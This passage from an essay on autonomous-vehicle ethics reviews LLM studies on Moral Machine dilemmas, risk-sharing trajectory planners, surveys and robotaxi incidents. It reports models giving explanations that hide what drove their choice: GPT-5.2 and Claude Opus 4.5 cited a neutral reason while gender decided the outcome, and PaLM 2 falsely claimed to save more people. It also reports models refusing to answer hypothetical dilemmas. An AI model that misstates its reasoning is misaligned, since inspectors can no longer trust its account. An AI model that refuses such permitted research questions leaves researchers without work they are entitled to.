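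Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's cases were unbalanced, which can make a model's preference for a label look like a moral preference. For example, if elderly people died more often in Case 1 than in Case 2, a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to favour the young. With balanced cases, some models chose more or less at random on several features.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. Their conclusion is convincing for Llama 2, which is small and old. They also report that minor rewording shifted some preferences in every model they tested, though the models did well on cases with no conflict of values. Labels therefore seem to matter most when neither option is clearly better.

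All 75 configurations behind the scaling result received the same prompt, so part of the improvement with size could come from larger models being less easily swayed by labels. Takemoto expects the direction of the trend to stay the same with other wordings, but that needs testing.

### Languages and countries

In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) varied the language of the cases, using the website's translations into ten languages. They generated 6,500 cases with the website's code and told each model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose a scenario by typing only "1" or "2". The cases came in sessions of thirteen, as on the website, and one invalid reply meant repeating the whole session. The researchers excluded Llama 2 because it refused in every session. Across all the models, the share of invalid sessions ranged from 1% in English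 to 38% in Arabic.

The models' preferences shifted with the language of the prompt, but the shifts did not match the cultural differences between speakers. Llama 3 70B, for example, favoured pedestrians more when prompted in Eastern languages than in Western ones, whereas people in the Moral Machine's Eastern and Western clusters of countries hardly differ on this. None of the models reproduced the Moral Machine's three clusters. Language is only a rough proxy for culture, though. The study treats French as a Western language, although France belongs to the Southern cluster.

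Vida and colleagues' most surprising result was that Llama 3 70B preferred to save fewer people, pets over humans, and passengers over pedestrians. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's tests, the same model's preferences were among the closest to people's, with a distance of 0.7. Vida and colleagues also got different results from Takemoto for GPT-3.5, and they suggest that asking which case is "better" may prompt a model to give a more moral answer.

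Another possibility is that Llama 3 70B misunderstood the task and often typed the number of the group it meant to save. Vida and colleagues measured the typical gap between a model's AMCEs and the human ones. Three models that chose at random had gaps of 0.32 to 0.34. A model with exactly the reverse of the human preferences would have a gap about twice as large, and Llama 3 70B's was 0.67. This explanation is uncertain because the model showed little preference about age in either direction, but it is more plausible than a real preference for running over as many people as possible.

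Later work has not found that models adapt well to their users' cultures. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes MultiTP, in which Jin and colleagues extended the Moral Machine to 107 languages. Most of the 19 models they tested agreed only weakly with the preferences of people in the countries concerned. Models' answers generally resemble those of people in rich Western democracies. Translation does not fully explain this. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used other moral questions, including a set that people had judged in their own languages, and models still matched those judgements best in English.

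In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci change the question from whom to spare to whom a robot should help first. In one scenario, a hotel robot can evacuate either three wheelchair users or one. They collected 57,600 decisions from GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The prompts paired the United States with English, China with Chinese, Japan with Japanese and Mexico with Spanish.

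The researchers then checked whether each model favoured larger groups, younger people and people of higher status most strongly in the countries where Moral Machine users had done so. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model puts every pair of countries in the same order as the users did and −1 if it reverses every pair. The overall result was 0.086, close to no relationship. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.315. Telling a model which country it was serving and describing that country's tendencies consistently improved the order, but asking it to reason step by step sometimes made it worse.

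The audit shows that these models do not adjust to a country as its Moral Machine results would suggest. It is less clear whether they should. Most users in all four countries spared the larger group, so a robot that always helped the larger group would match the majority in each and still fail the audit. People may also feel differently about who gets help first than about who dies.

The results may also reflect a bias towards option A. The larger, younger or higher-status side was always option A, and in most of the conditions where a model treated all four countries alike, it chose A every time. The researchers checked for this bias by subtracting the same small amount from every score, but this was a weak check because it could hardly have changed the order of the countries. Swapping the options would have been a better test.

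### Do the explanations match the choices?

PaLM 2's false claim about saving more people raises the question of whether a model's explanations are any guide to its choices. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated

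gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain would be a third.

On average, the models' explanations helped predict their choices, but less for the Moral Machine's cases than for any of the other six sets of questions. The gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Explanations from some small models made predictions of their choices less accurate. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%. Mayne and colleagues warn that the sets differ in many ways, which makes it hard to say why the gain was smallest for the Moral Machine's cases.

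In one case relevant to the German ban on using personal features, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. An inspector who read only the first explanation would conclude that gender had played no part. Running the case again with one feature changed exposed the problem, and this test also works for cars that give no explanations.

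### When the dilemma is a picture

People see the Moral Machine's cases as pictures, but most of these studies gave models text. A car would also rely heavily on cameras. For *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues wrote their own dilemmas and presented each one to six models as text, as a video-game-style picture that included the text, and as the model's own written description of that picture. The third version shows whether a change in a model's answers comes from the extra detail or from the picture itself.

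With text, most models were more likely to act when this would save more people. Llama 3.2 90B acted about 10% of the time when this would sacrifice ten people to save one, and about 60% of the time when it would sacrifice one to save ten. With pictures, it acted between 30% and 35% of the time, regardless of how many people would be saved or sacrificed. LLaVA, an older model, went from rarely acting with text to almost always acting with pictures. Answers based on the models' own descriptions of the pictures were mostly similar to those based on the original text, and all six models could read the words in the pictures accurately, so poor reading does not explain the change.

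In another experiment, Yang and colleagues varied the number of people and their race, gender and profession. Switching from descriptions to pictures reduced the influence of numbers on Qwen3-VL-8B's choices from about 22% to under 5%, and increased the influence of personal features from 58% to 95%. This shift would make a car's choices worse by almost any of the standards discussed so far.

These results come from game-like scenes and from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show what the newest models would do with images from a real camera. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Qwen model were more consistent than the others when the numbers varied, which suggests that better training or greater size can reduce the problem. But the study gives good reason to doubt that a model will respond to images the way it responds to text.

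### What a small distance is worth

Even a perfectly reliable distance would sometimes reward the wrong behaviour, because it counts every departure from the human average as an error, including a departure from prejudice. The human AMCE for social status is 0.35. A model that ignored status would be 0.35 away from people on this feature, the same distance as a model with an AMCE of 0.70, which favoured executives over homeless people twice as strongly as people did.

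A model that ignored age, gender, fitness and status, as the German ethics code requires, but matched people exactly on the other five features would have a distance of √(0.49² + 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²), or about 0.63. That is no better than the closest of the 52 models, which did use personal features. The model could get closer to 0 only by discriminating on at least one of the four features it ignored.

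Takemoto defends using the human averages by arguing that many moral benchmarks assign one correct answer to each question, often by collecting people's labels. This works for established norms but not for dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. For those dilemmas, Takemoto prefers to preserve the distribution of preferences, so that a model's answers reflect how strongly people lean each way. Takemoto does not claim that the averages are a universal moral standard, and notes that they mainly reflect Western participants.

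This is a good objection to marking each answer right or wrong. Respondents spared the larger group in about 76% of cases, so a test that always counted this as the correct answer would treat the other 24% as mistakes. But the distance still treats one average as right for each of the nine features, and these averages do not preserve the distribution of opinion, because very different mixes of opinion can produce the same AMCE.

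It is also unclear why a car should imitate the proportions of people's choices. If most people want cars to save more lives, a car that does so every time seems better than one that does so three times in four. A model that matched people on seven features and spared humans and larger groups about 97% of the time would still have a distance of nearly 0.6 from them. The slow improvement in the largest models may be partly due to this penalty for consistency, rather than to difficulty in learning what people value.

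Matching proportions makes more sense when researchers use a model to simulate survey respondents, but the evidence for that use is discouraging. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o two of the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, 200 times each. They first had to tell it that the scenarios were hypothetical, because it often refused to answer. In the first survey, it judged swerving to save ten pedestrians to be the moral choice every time, whereas 21% to 26% of people thought the car should stay on course. Its ratings also varied much less than people's.

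GPT-4o did not reproduce the social dilemma either. On a scale up to 100, it rated its likelihood of buying a car that saved the most lives at 66 with a family member on board and 71 with a co-worker. For a car that protected its passengers, it gave 14 and 21, whereas people preferred to buy the protective car. A model has no life or family to lose, so its ratings are weak evidence of what customers will do.

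### Learned values or remembered results?

A model might also give answers close to people's because its training data included the Moral Machine. Takemoto replies that the number of possible cases is effectively infinite, so a model is unlikely to have seen the same ones and could not succeed by memorising them. But a model could still have learned the results, because newspapers, textbooks and hundreds of academic papers report that people spared humans, larger groups and the young. A model that had learned these three facts could get much closer to the human averages without having seen any of the cases, and larger models generally memorise more of their training data.

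The models were evidently not just reproducing the published results, because GPT-4, GPT-4o and the Gemini models slightly or moderately favoured large people over fit ones, the reverse of what the website's users did. But developers rarely disclose their training data, so nobody can say how much of the remaining agreement comes from memorization. Researchers could test this by prompting models for the Moral Machine's results and checking whether those that reproduce them most accurately also match users' choices most closely. They could also compare the models with people on new dilemmas with no published results.

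### From answering to driving

Even if memory played no part, these tests would still measure only answers to text questions. A real car must also recognise people and estimate risks, which the model does not have to do. Vida and colleagues told the model that it was a self-driving car, but its task was still to type a number.

Speed is another obstacle. As bin Ahmad and Takemoto point out, a car may have only milliseconds to decide, and the models whose choices are closest to people's are generally the largest and slowest. Extended reasoning helps small models most but takes time. Engineers could train a smaller, faster model to copy a large one's answers, but they would have to test the copy separately because it might not have learned the same preferences.

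## A route planner that distributes risk

In real traffic, an autonomous car rarely faces the certain deaths of the Moral Machine's dilemmas. It affects people's safety mostly through ordinary decisions about how fast to drive, how much room to leave and whether to overtake. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist puts her at more risk, and moving towards the truck puts the car's occupant at more risk, because the truck is much heavier. A crash is unlikely wherever the car drives, but its position affects how the risk is divided between the cyclist and the occupant.

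The moral question remains when the outcomes are uncertain. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that a utilitarian prefers one certain death to two certain deaths, but may not know whether to prefer a one-in-two chance of one death to a one-in-three chance of two. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.50 against 0.67), but utilitarians don't have to rank risks by expected deaths. Small risks also add up across a fleet. A manoeuvre with a 20-in-a-million risk of injuring someone will injure about 20 people if the fleet repeats it a million times.

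Carmakers have known for years that software can shift risk in this way. Krügel and Uhl describe a 2014 Google patent for adjusting a car's position in its lane. The car might move away from a truck for its own safety, even if this brought it closer to a small car on the other side, or it might leave more room for vulnerable road users.

### How the planner chooses a path

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, at the Technical University of Munich, designed a planner that divides risk deliberately, and described it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. A trajectory is a path together with the car's speed along it. Ten times a second, the planner does the following:

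1. It generates many trajectories for the next two seconds, varying the car's speed and its position across the road.
2. It estimates the risk that each trajectory creates for each road user, including the car's own occupant.
3. It sets aside trajectories that are physically impossible, lead to a collision or exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
4. It scores the remaining trajectories and follows the one with the lowest cost.

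The planner calculates risk as R = p × H, where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would do. To estimate *p*, a neural network predicts where the other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's velocity. When road users A and B collide, the change for A is

Δv(A) = [m(B) / (m(A) + m(B))] × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 v(A) v(B) cos α),

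where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The square root is their speed relative to each other, and the fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of it. A second formula converts this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c(area))).

The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for people outside them, such as cyclists. The last constant depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. *H* is the estimated probability of an injury of level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. A trajectory's risk to a person is the highest value of *p* × *H* along it.

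If at least one trajectory stays below the maximum acceptable risk, the planner also considers travel time and comfort when it compares the acceptable ones. If none does, it ignores both and considers only the cost of the risk. Four terms determine that cost for *n* road users:

- Total risk: J(B) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n.
- Equality: J(E) is the average difference between two people's risks, taken over all pairs.
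- The worst-off person: J(M) = (highest H)^γ. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks this term because it leaves out the usually tiny probability.
- Responsibility: J(R) = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, where each *r* is at least 0 and less than 1, and is higher for people who are more responsible for the danger.

The cost of the risk is then

w(B) J(B) + w(E) J(E) + w(M) J(M) − (w(B)/n) J(R),

where each *w* is a weight. Subtracting the last term makes the planner give less weight to the risk of people who helped to create it. A road user may be responsible because she broke a traffic rule, because she had more room to avoid the collision, or simply because she is driving a heavy vehicle.

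### One cyclist and one oncoming car

Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. It can pass close to the cyclist, pass wide or wait behind her. At passing speed, hitting the cyclist would cause her a harm of 0.5 and leave the occupant unhurt, while hitting the oncoming car would cause the occupant and the other driver a harm of 0.3 each. Passing close has a 40-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist and a 10-in-a-million chance of hitting the oncoming car. Passing wide reverses these chances. Waiting has a 10-in-a-million chance of bumping the cyclist at low speed, which would cause her a harm of 0.1. The table gives the resulting risks per million.

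| | Pass close | Pass wide | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Occupant's risk | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Average risk | 8.7 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Average difference | 11.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Highest harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Waiting is best on every measure of risk, so the only reason to pass is to save time. If the maximum acceptable risk for anyone were 10 in a million, the planner would reject both ways of passing and wait. If it were 15 in a million, the planner would reject only the close pass.

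With a limit above 20 in a million, both ways of passing are acceptable, so the choice depends on the weights. Passing close has the lower total risk, but passing wide divides the risk more equally. The worst-off term is the same for both because the planner counts the harm of hitting the cyclist in full, however unlikely it is. The planner therefore selects passing wide if the weight on equality is more than 15% of the weight on total risk.

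Responsibility can reverse the result. With weights of 0.53 for total risk and 0.12 for equality, the car would normally pass wide of the cyclist. But if she has broken a rule and her *r* is 0.5, the planner counts only half her risk in the total, and the car passes close to her.

The researchers did not want the planner to punish anyone, but the original paper's formula could do so, because it subtracts the responsibility term without dividing its weight by *n*. With three road users, the cyclist's risk adds a third of its value to the cost through the average, while the responsibility term subtracts half. Ignoring the equality term, endangering her would therefore lower a trajectory's cost. Geisslinger recognises this problem in his dissertation and adds the missing division.

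### Two thousand simulated drives

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated driving problems. Some replay recorded traffic from Europe, the United States and China, and others are dangerous situations designed by hand. The other road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car. This makes it meaningless to ask who could have avoided a collision, so the researchers left out the responsibility term.

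They compared the planner with a selfish version, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard version, which ignores risk when scoring trajectories. In the dissertation, Geisslinger also tested each principle on its own. The table shows the total harm from all the crashes, on a scale where 1 equals one certain serious injury. The bystanders also include pedestrians and cyclists.

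| Planner | Car's occupants | All bystanders | Pedestrians and cyclists | Occupants and bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

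Considering risk at all made by far the largest difference. Even the selfish planner more than halved the harm to bystanders, because a car that avoids crashes to protect its occupants also avoids hitting other people.

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% and raised harm to its own occupants by 6%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car. But harm to people in other vehicles, calculated from the table by subtracting harm to pedestrians and cyclists from harm to all bystanders, rose from 3.16 with the selfish planner to 4.23 with the combined one. That increase of 1.07 is twice the increase for the car's own occupants.

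These differences may be partly chance. No crash can add more than 1 to a person's harm, so as few as two collisions could explain the whole improvement for pedestrians and cyclists. The original paper, which weighted the principles equally, found that the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to bystanders, and attributed this partly to the small number of accidents.

The case for combining several principles is also weaker than the theory suggests. Minimising only total risk did slightly better than the combination for occupants and for bystanders as a whole, and was only 0.08 worse for pedestrians and cyclists. Protecting only the worst-off person did more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did. The term for the worst-off person ignores probability, so the planner can make a crash much more likely in order to make the worst possible crash slightly less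 severe. Leben's algorithm compares chances of survival, so this result doesn't count against his version of maximin.

The maximum acceptable risk affected total harm more than the choice between the selfish and combined planners did. A limit of 10 in a million reduced the combined planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 but hardly changed how the harm was divided. Tightening the limit to 1 in a million raised total harm to 12.73, probably because the other vehicles never react, so driving slowly or stopping can cause a crash.

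The scenarios are much more dangerous than everyday driving. The winning programs in two phases of a 2023 competition on CommonRoad solved only 36% and 50% of them. The harm totals are useful for comparing planners, but not for predicting how many people a real fleet would injure. According to TUM (2023), the university planned to test the software on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR.

### Risk from the other person's viewpoint

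The planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's own sensor data and predictions. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that other road users may face a different risk from the one it calculates. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower car through that car's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The planner has the automated car's intended path and may correctly calculate that there is enough room, but the other driver did not see the car coming and cannot predict what it will do next.

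Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that two road users can face different risks because a collision would hurt one more than the other, or because one is less certain of how the other will move. They say the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. It does account for severity, because its harm formula gives a cyclist and a car's occupant different values for the same collision. They are right that the planner leaves out what other road users know about the automated car.

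The planner can minimise the risk to its own car (egoistic), to other road users (altruistic) or to both (collective). The 683 CommonRoad scenarios used to test it comprised 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 scenarios from recorded traffic on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the worst overall result because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently helping the others more.

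The collective setting also changed how the car drove. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped and let it pass. In one merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise waited for a larger gap.

This is good evidence that the viewpoint affects a car's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the collective setting makes people safer. There are hardly any models of how well other drivers can predict an automated car, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty by hand at a low, medium or high level, the same for everyone in a scenario. A planner also tends to score well on the measure it minimises. They did not run the Munich planner for comparison, so the results don't show that their planner divides risk better.

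The percentages reflect both the danger other people are in and the danger they would have reason to fear. If the automated car knows exactly where it will go, the other driver's ignorance of its path makes a collision more likely only if she reacts badly, for example by braking or swerving in surprise, and the simulated drivers never react. The chance of frightening people is a good reason to drive differently, but fright is a different harm from injury.

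The Munich planner's limited viewpoint causes another problem, because the car calculates its own chance of colliding with everyone nearby, but each other person's chance of colliding only with the car. If it added up the occupant's risks, the occupant would look worse off than everyone else, and the equality term would unfairly favour the occupant. Geisslinger instead treats the occupant's risk from each possible collision as a separate entry. In the worked example, the occupant gets two entries, one for the cyclist and one for the oncoming car. With weights of 0.53 and 0.12, the car would then pass close to the cyclist instead of wide. How the planner counts risks can therefore determine who bears more risk, even when the weights and the traffic stay the same.

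Critics have also questioned the principles themselves. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The Munich researchers would accept the second point, since their reason for combining the principles is that each leads to unattractive results on its own. But a weighted sum only specifies how to trade the principles off, and somebody still has to justify the weights.

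### Learning from rare dangers

The Munich planner follows hand-written formulas. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, instead trained a program by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and learns from the results. Their measure of risk comes from the Munich planner. The program chooses a target speed, a position across the road and a time in which to reach them, and ordinary control software then steers the car.

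Training has two goals. The program earns rewards for driving well and pays a cost for exposing anyone to risk. It has to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected total risk ≤ η,

where η is a limit set in advance. A multiplier on the cost rises while the program exceeds the limit, so risky driving becomes steadily less worthwhile.

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so a program trained equally on every moment would get little practice with them. Li and Okhrin store the program's past experiences and replay the high-risk ones more often. They used real traffic data that included pedestrians and cyclists, and report that the program reduced risk more than the comparison methods and still drove well.

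The limit applies to the expected total over a drive, so a program could satisfy it by balancing one dangerous manoeuvre with many safe ones. The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk, by contrast, rules out a dangerous manoeuvre whenever a safer one is available. The training also gave the program unusually good information about pedestrians and cyclists, the people it most needed to protect. The risk calculation used their actual future paths with some random error added, whereas a car on the road has to predict where they will go. For other vehicles, the calculation used predicted movements.

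### How people divide risk

Survey evidence on sharing risk is more encouraging than the earlier studies, in which death was certain. Krügel and Uhl showed 1,807 people in Germany, a sample representative by age, gender and region, a picture of an automated car driving between two other road users. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and could move the car to any of 99 positions. The chance of a collision was very small. It was lowest in the middle and rose as the car moved closer to either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

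On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers and closer to the one with fewer. If they had cared only about avoiding collisions, they would have left it in the middle. The shift was small, about two positions for each unit increase in the ratio of passengers. Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but that difference could have been due to chance.

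Participants chose similar positions when Krügel and Uhl asked them to imagine sitting in the automated car, although leaving the middle increased their own risk. They generally understood this. In a follow-up study, 92% of 108 people knew the middle was safest for the car. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain deaths, and that the social dilemma may therefore be less severe in ordinary traffic.

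The first suggestion is plausible, because accepting a slightly higher risk is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting death. The second needs different evidence, because the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found concerns which car people would buy, and Krügel and Uhl asked only where the car should drive. They acknowledge that participants may not have identified with the passenger, and propose an experiment in which people lose money if their car crashes.

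Other studies suggest that people pay attention to consequences. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), which proposes judging routine manoeuvres by human reasons, cites a 2019 study by Meder and colleagues as evidence that people use consequentialist reasoning in moral judgements. In the experiments reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), most participants had their cars save five pedestrians rather than the driver.

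The Munich planner could not follow the clearest preference in Krügel and Uhl's survey, because it has no information about how many people are in another vehicle. It treats a full minibus as one road user, just like a car with only a driver. Krügel and Uhl suggest that connected vehicles could one day exchange this information.

### Who sets the weights

The original paper left the weights open and suggested that they might vary between countries or even individuals. Geisslinger later estimated them with an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Participants answered nine questions about two people other than themselves who were in unspecified danger. Geisslinger bases this approach on Rawls.

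In one question, both options have a total risk of 0.48. In option A, the first person has an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6, and the second is safe. In option B, the first has a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4, and the second has a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. Choosing A gives more weight to avoiding the worst harm, while choosing B gives more weight to equality.

Geisslinger had 247 participants after excluding people who clicked through too quickly. Their average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off person and 11.7% for equality. Geisslinger used these weights for the combined planner in the table above. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers. Random answers would have fitted about 7% of the time, so the three principles describe most participants' choices well.

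About 80% of the participants were men, most were in their twenties, and Germans were heavily over-represented, so the sample does not represent any population. Individual answers varied widely, and Geisslinger concedes that the average is a compromise, not a consensus. Some participants might find the average settings unacceptable, but the survey included no question about this.

The survey's weights may also have a different effect on the road. The survey used probabilities such as 20% or 80%, so risk and harm were numbers of similar size. In traffic, risks are usually tiny, but the harm of the worst possible collision remains large. The exponent γ brings the two closer together. The researchers chose its value, as well as the weights that balance risk against travel time. Respondents gave the worst-off person a weight of 34.7%, but its practical effect depends on these numbers, which they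 did not see.

Letting owners set the weights would bring back some of the problems of the ethical knob. None of the principles favours occupants as such, but an owner who saw the simulation results would have a selfish reason to choose total risk over equality, because equality did 58% more harm to the car's occupants. A single setting for all cars would avoid this. Regulators would have to decide how much risk is acceptable as well as how to divide it, and the simulations suggest that deciding how much is acceptable could prevent more injuries.

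### Whom the harm model makes costlier to hit

By design, the harm model leaves out age, gender and quality of life, and it does not rank death against a severe lifelong injury. But its harm estimates still differ between people. For the same change in velocity, the estimate is higher for a cyclist than for a driver, because the cyclist has no protection. It is also higher for people in light cars than for people in heavy ones, because a lighter car's velocity changes more in a collision. If a 1,500-kilogram automated car meets another car head-on and each is travelling at 10 metres per second, the velocity of a 1,000-kilogram car changes by 12 metres per second and that of a 2,000-kilogram car by 8.6.

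Buying a larger car could therefore make automated cars a little more likely to drive close to you. This objection resembles the one about motorcyclists' helmets but is weaker, because heavy cars, unlike helmets, endanger other people. For the same reason, the planner's responsibility term gives slightly less weight to the risks of people in heavy vehicles.

The crash records also introduced a bias. They made a collision on the driver's side look worse than the same collision on the passenger's side, because a car always has a driver but often no front passenger. A planner using those figures would have treated a hit on the passenger's side as less harmful, even when somebody was sitting there. The researchers corrected this by treating the two sides alike.

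Leaving out age prevents the planner from giving someone's life less weight because she is old, but it also makes the planner ignore differences in how easily people are injured. The planner assigns a frail 80-year-old cyclist the same harm value as a healthy 25-year-old, although the same collision would probably hurt her more. It therefore underestimates her risk and may pass too close. The researchers probably used the same model to calculate harm in the simulated crashes, in which case the simulations would not reveal this error. Comparing the model's estimates with injuries from real crashes, separately for older and younger people, would show how large the error is.

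## Tests built from ordinary driving

Route planners divide small risks because those are the risks that cars usually face. Many engineers go further and doubt that a car will ever have to choose between two deaths. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, said its cars had driven millions of miles without facing such a choice, according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) calls the combination of circumstances required for such a choice "vanishingly unlikely" and adds that no such collisions appear in the news or in court decisions. Manufacturers say they are programming cars to be safe, not programming trolley problems, according to an interview published by Stanford HAI, Stanford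 University's AI institute.

In August 2026, David Twohig, who used to work for the robotaxi company Waymo, went further and called the dilemma a myth. He argued that a driverless car should in theory never reach a point where it cannot prevent the accident, according to *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), from the French motoring site Caradisiac.

Even a car that brakes hard and instantly cannot avoid every collision. At 50 kilometres an hour, it needs about 14 metres to stop, so it will hit anybody who steps out 10 metres ahead unless it can steer around them. It could rule this out only by driving very slowly past every parked van, and how much delay its passengers should accept for other people's safety is also an ethical question. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* reports that the major companies expect accidents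 to disappear eventually, but accept that for now a car may face an unavoidable collision.

### Rare for one fleet, less rare for a country

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan answered the weaker objection in the *Science* version of their surveys, arguing that even unlikely events will happen once millions of driverless cars are on the road, and that the software needs a rule for them even if they never happen. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) also rejects the objection, which he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument".

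A rough calculation shows how rare deaths from forced choices between victims might be. Americans suffered 39,254 traffic deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, according to *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026). That rate equals one death every 84 million miles. If one death in a hundred came from a forced choice between victims, there would be one such death every 8.4 billion miles, though nobody knows the real share.

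Raichelgauz's *Autonomous cars need common sense* puts Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 vehicles. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would average one such death about every 42 years, while the United States would have nearly 400 a year. Chatham's few million miles were therefore far too few to show that the problem will not arise when driverless cars are common.

The argument that cars need a rule is weaker, because "brake hard and stay in the lane" is already a rule, and engineers can write it without ranking anybody. It may still favour the occupant, as in the German commission's hillside case, which is a reason to examine it but not to make rare crashes the main test of a car's ethics.

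### What happened in three robotaxi incidents

In January 2026 a Waymo car braked from 27 kilometres an hour to 10 before hitting a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 22, according to MotorBox's *Waymo vuole dimostrare che i suoi robotaxi sono più sicuri degli umani*. An impact at 10 kilometres an hour has about a fifth of the energy of one at 22. But Waymo's estimate came from its own model, which had known limits and simulated only the driver's last-second reaction. A careful driver might have slowed down on seeing the school. Waymo has since published a new model, the Reference Driver, which simulates the whole sequence before a crash, including the driver's surprise.

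In June 2026 a Waymo taxi in London left a queue of traffic to turn right and collided with an oncoming motorbike (O'Malley, 2026, in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*). The two accounts raise the ethical questions of how fast to pass a school and how long to wait for a gap, and neither mentions a choice between victims.

A third incident, described in *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the tunnel problem. A scooter rider fell from the bike lane into the path of a Waymo car, which swerved left and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. The swerve protected the rider but could have endangered the car's occupants and other drivers. Unlike the car in the tunnel problem, however, the Waymo had room to miss everybody.

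These three incidents show that a driverless car cannot always prevent an accident, but they are too few to show how often forced choices occur. Crash totals would not show this either, because they do not record whether a car that hit one person could have hit another instead.

### Common sense as part of the driving test

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that the ethics of driverless cars should concentrate on mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning left across oncoming traffic. A car that slows down at every such crossing protects pedestrians but holds up traffic. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* summarises one of his objections to trolley cases, that they treat design as a purely moral problem. People who disagree about morality still have to share the roads, so they also need a political agreement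 and laws that fit it.

*From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test based on everyday driving. When a person takes a driving test, the examiner sees only a few situations and presumes that the driver's common sense will cover the rest. De Freitas and colleagues think a car's common sense should be tested rather than presumed. Like the dilemmas, their test would use difficult cases to reveal how a driver behaves, but they would change nearly everything else about the dilemmas.

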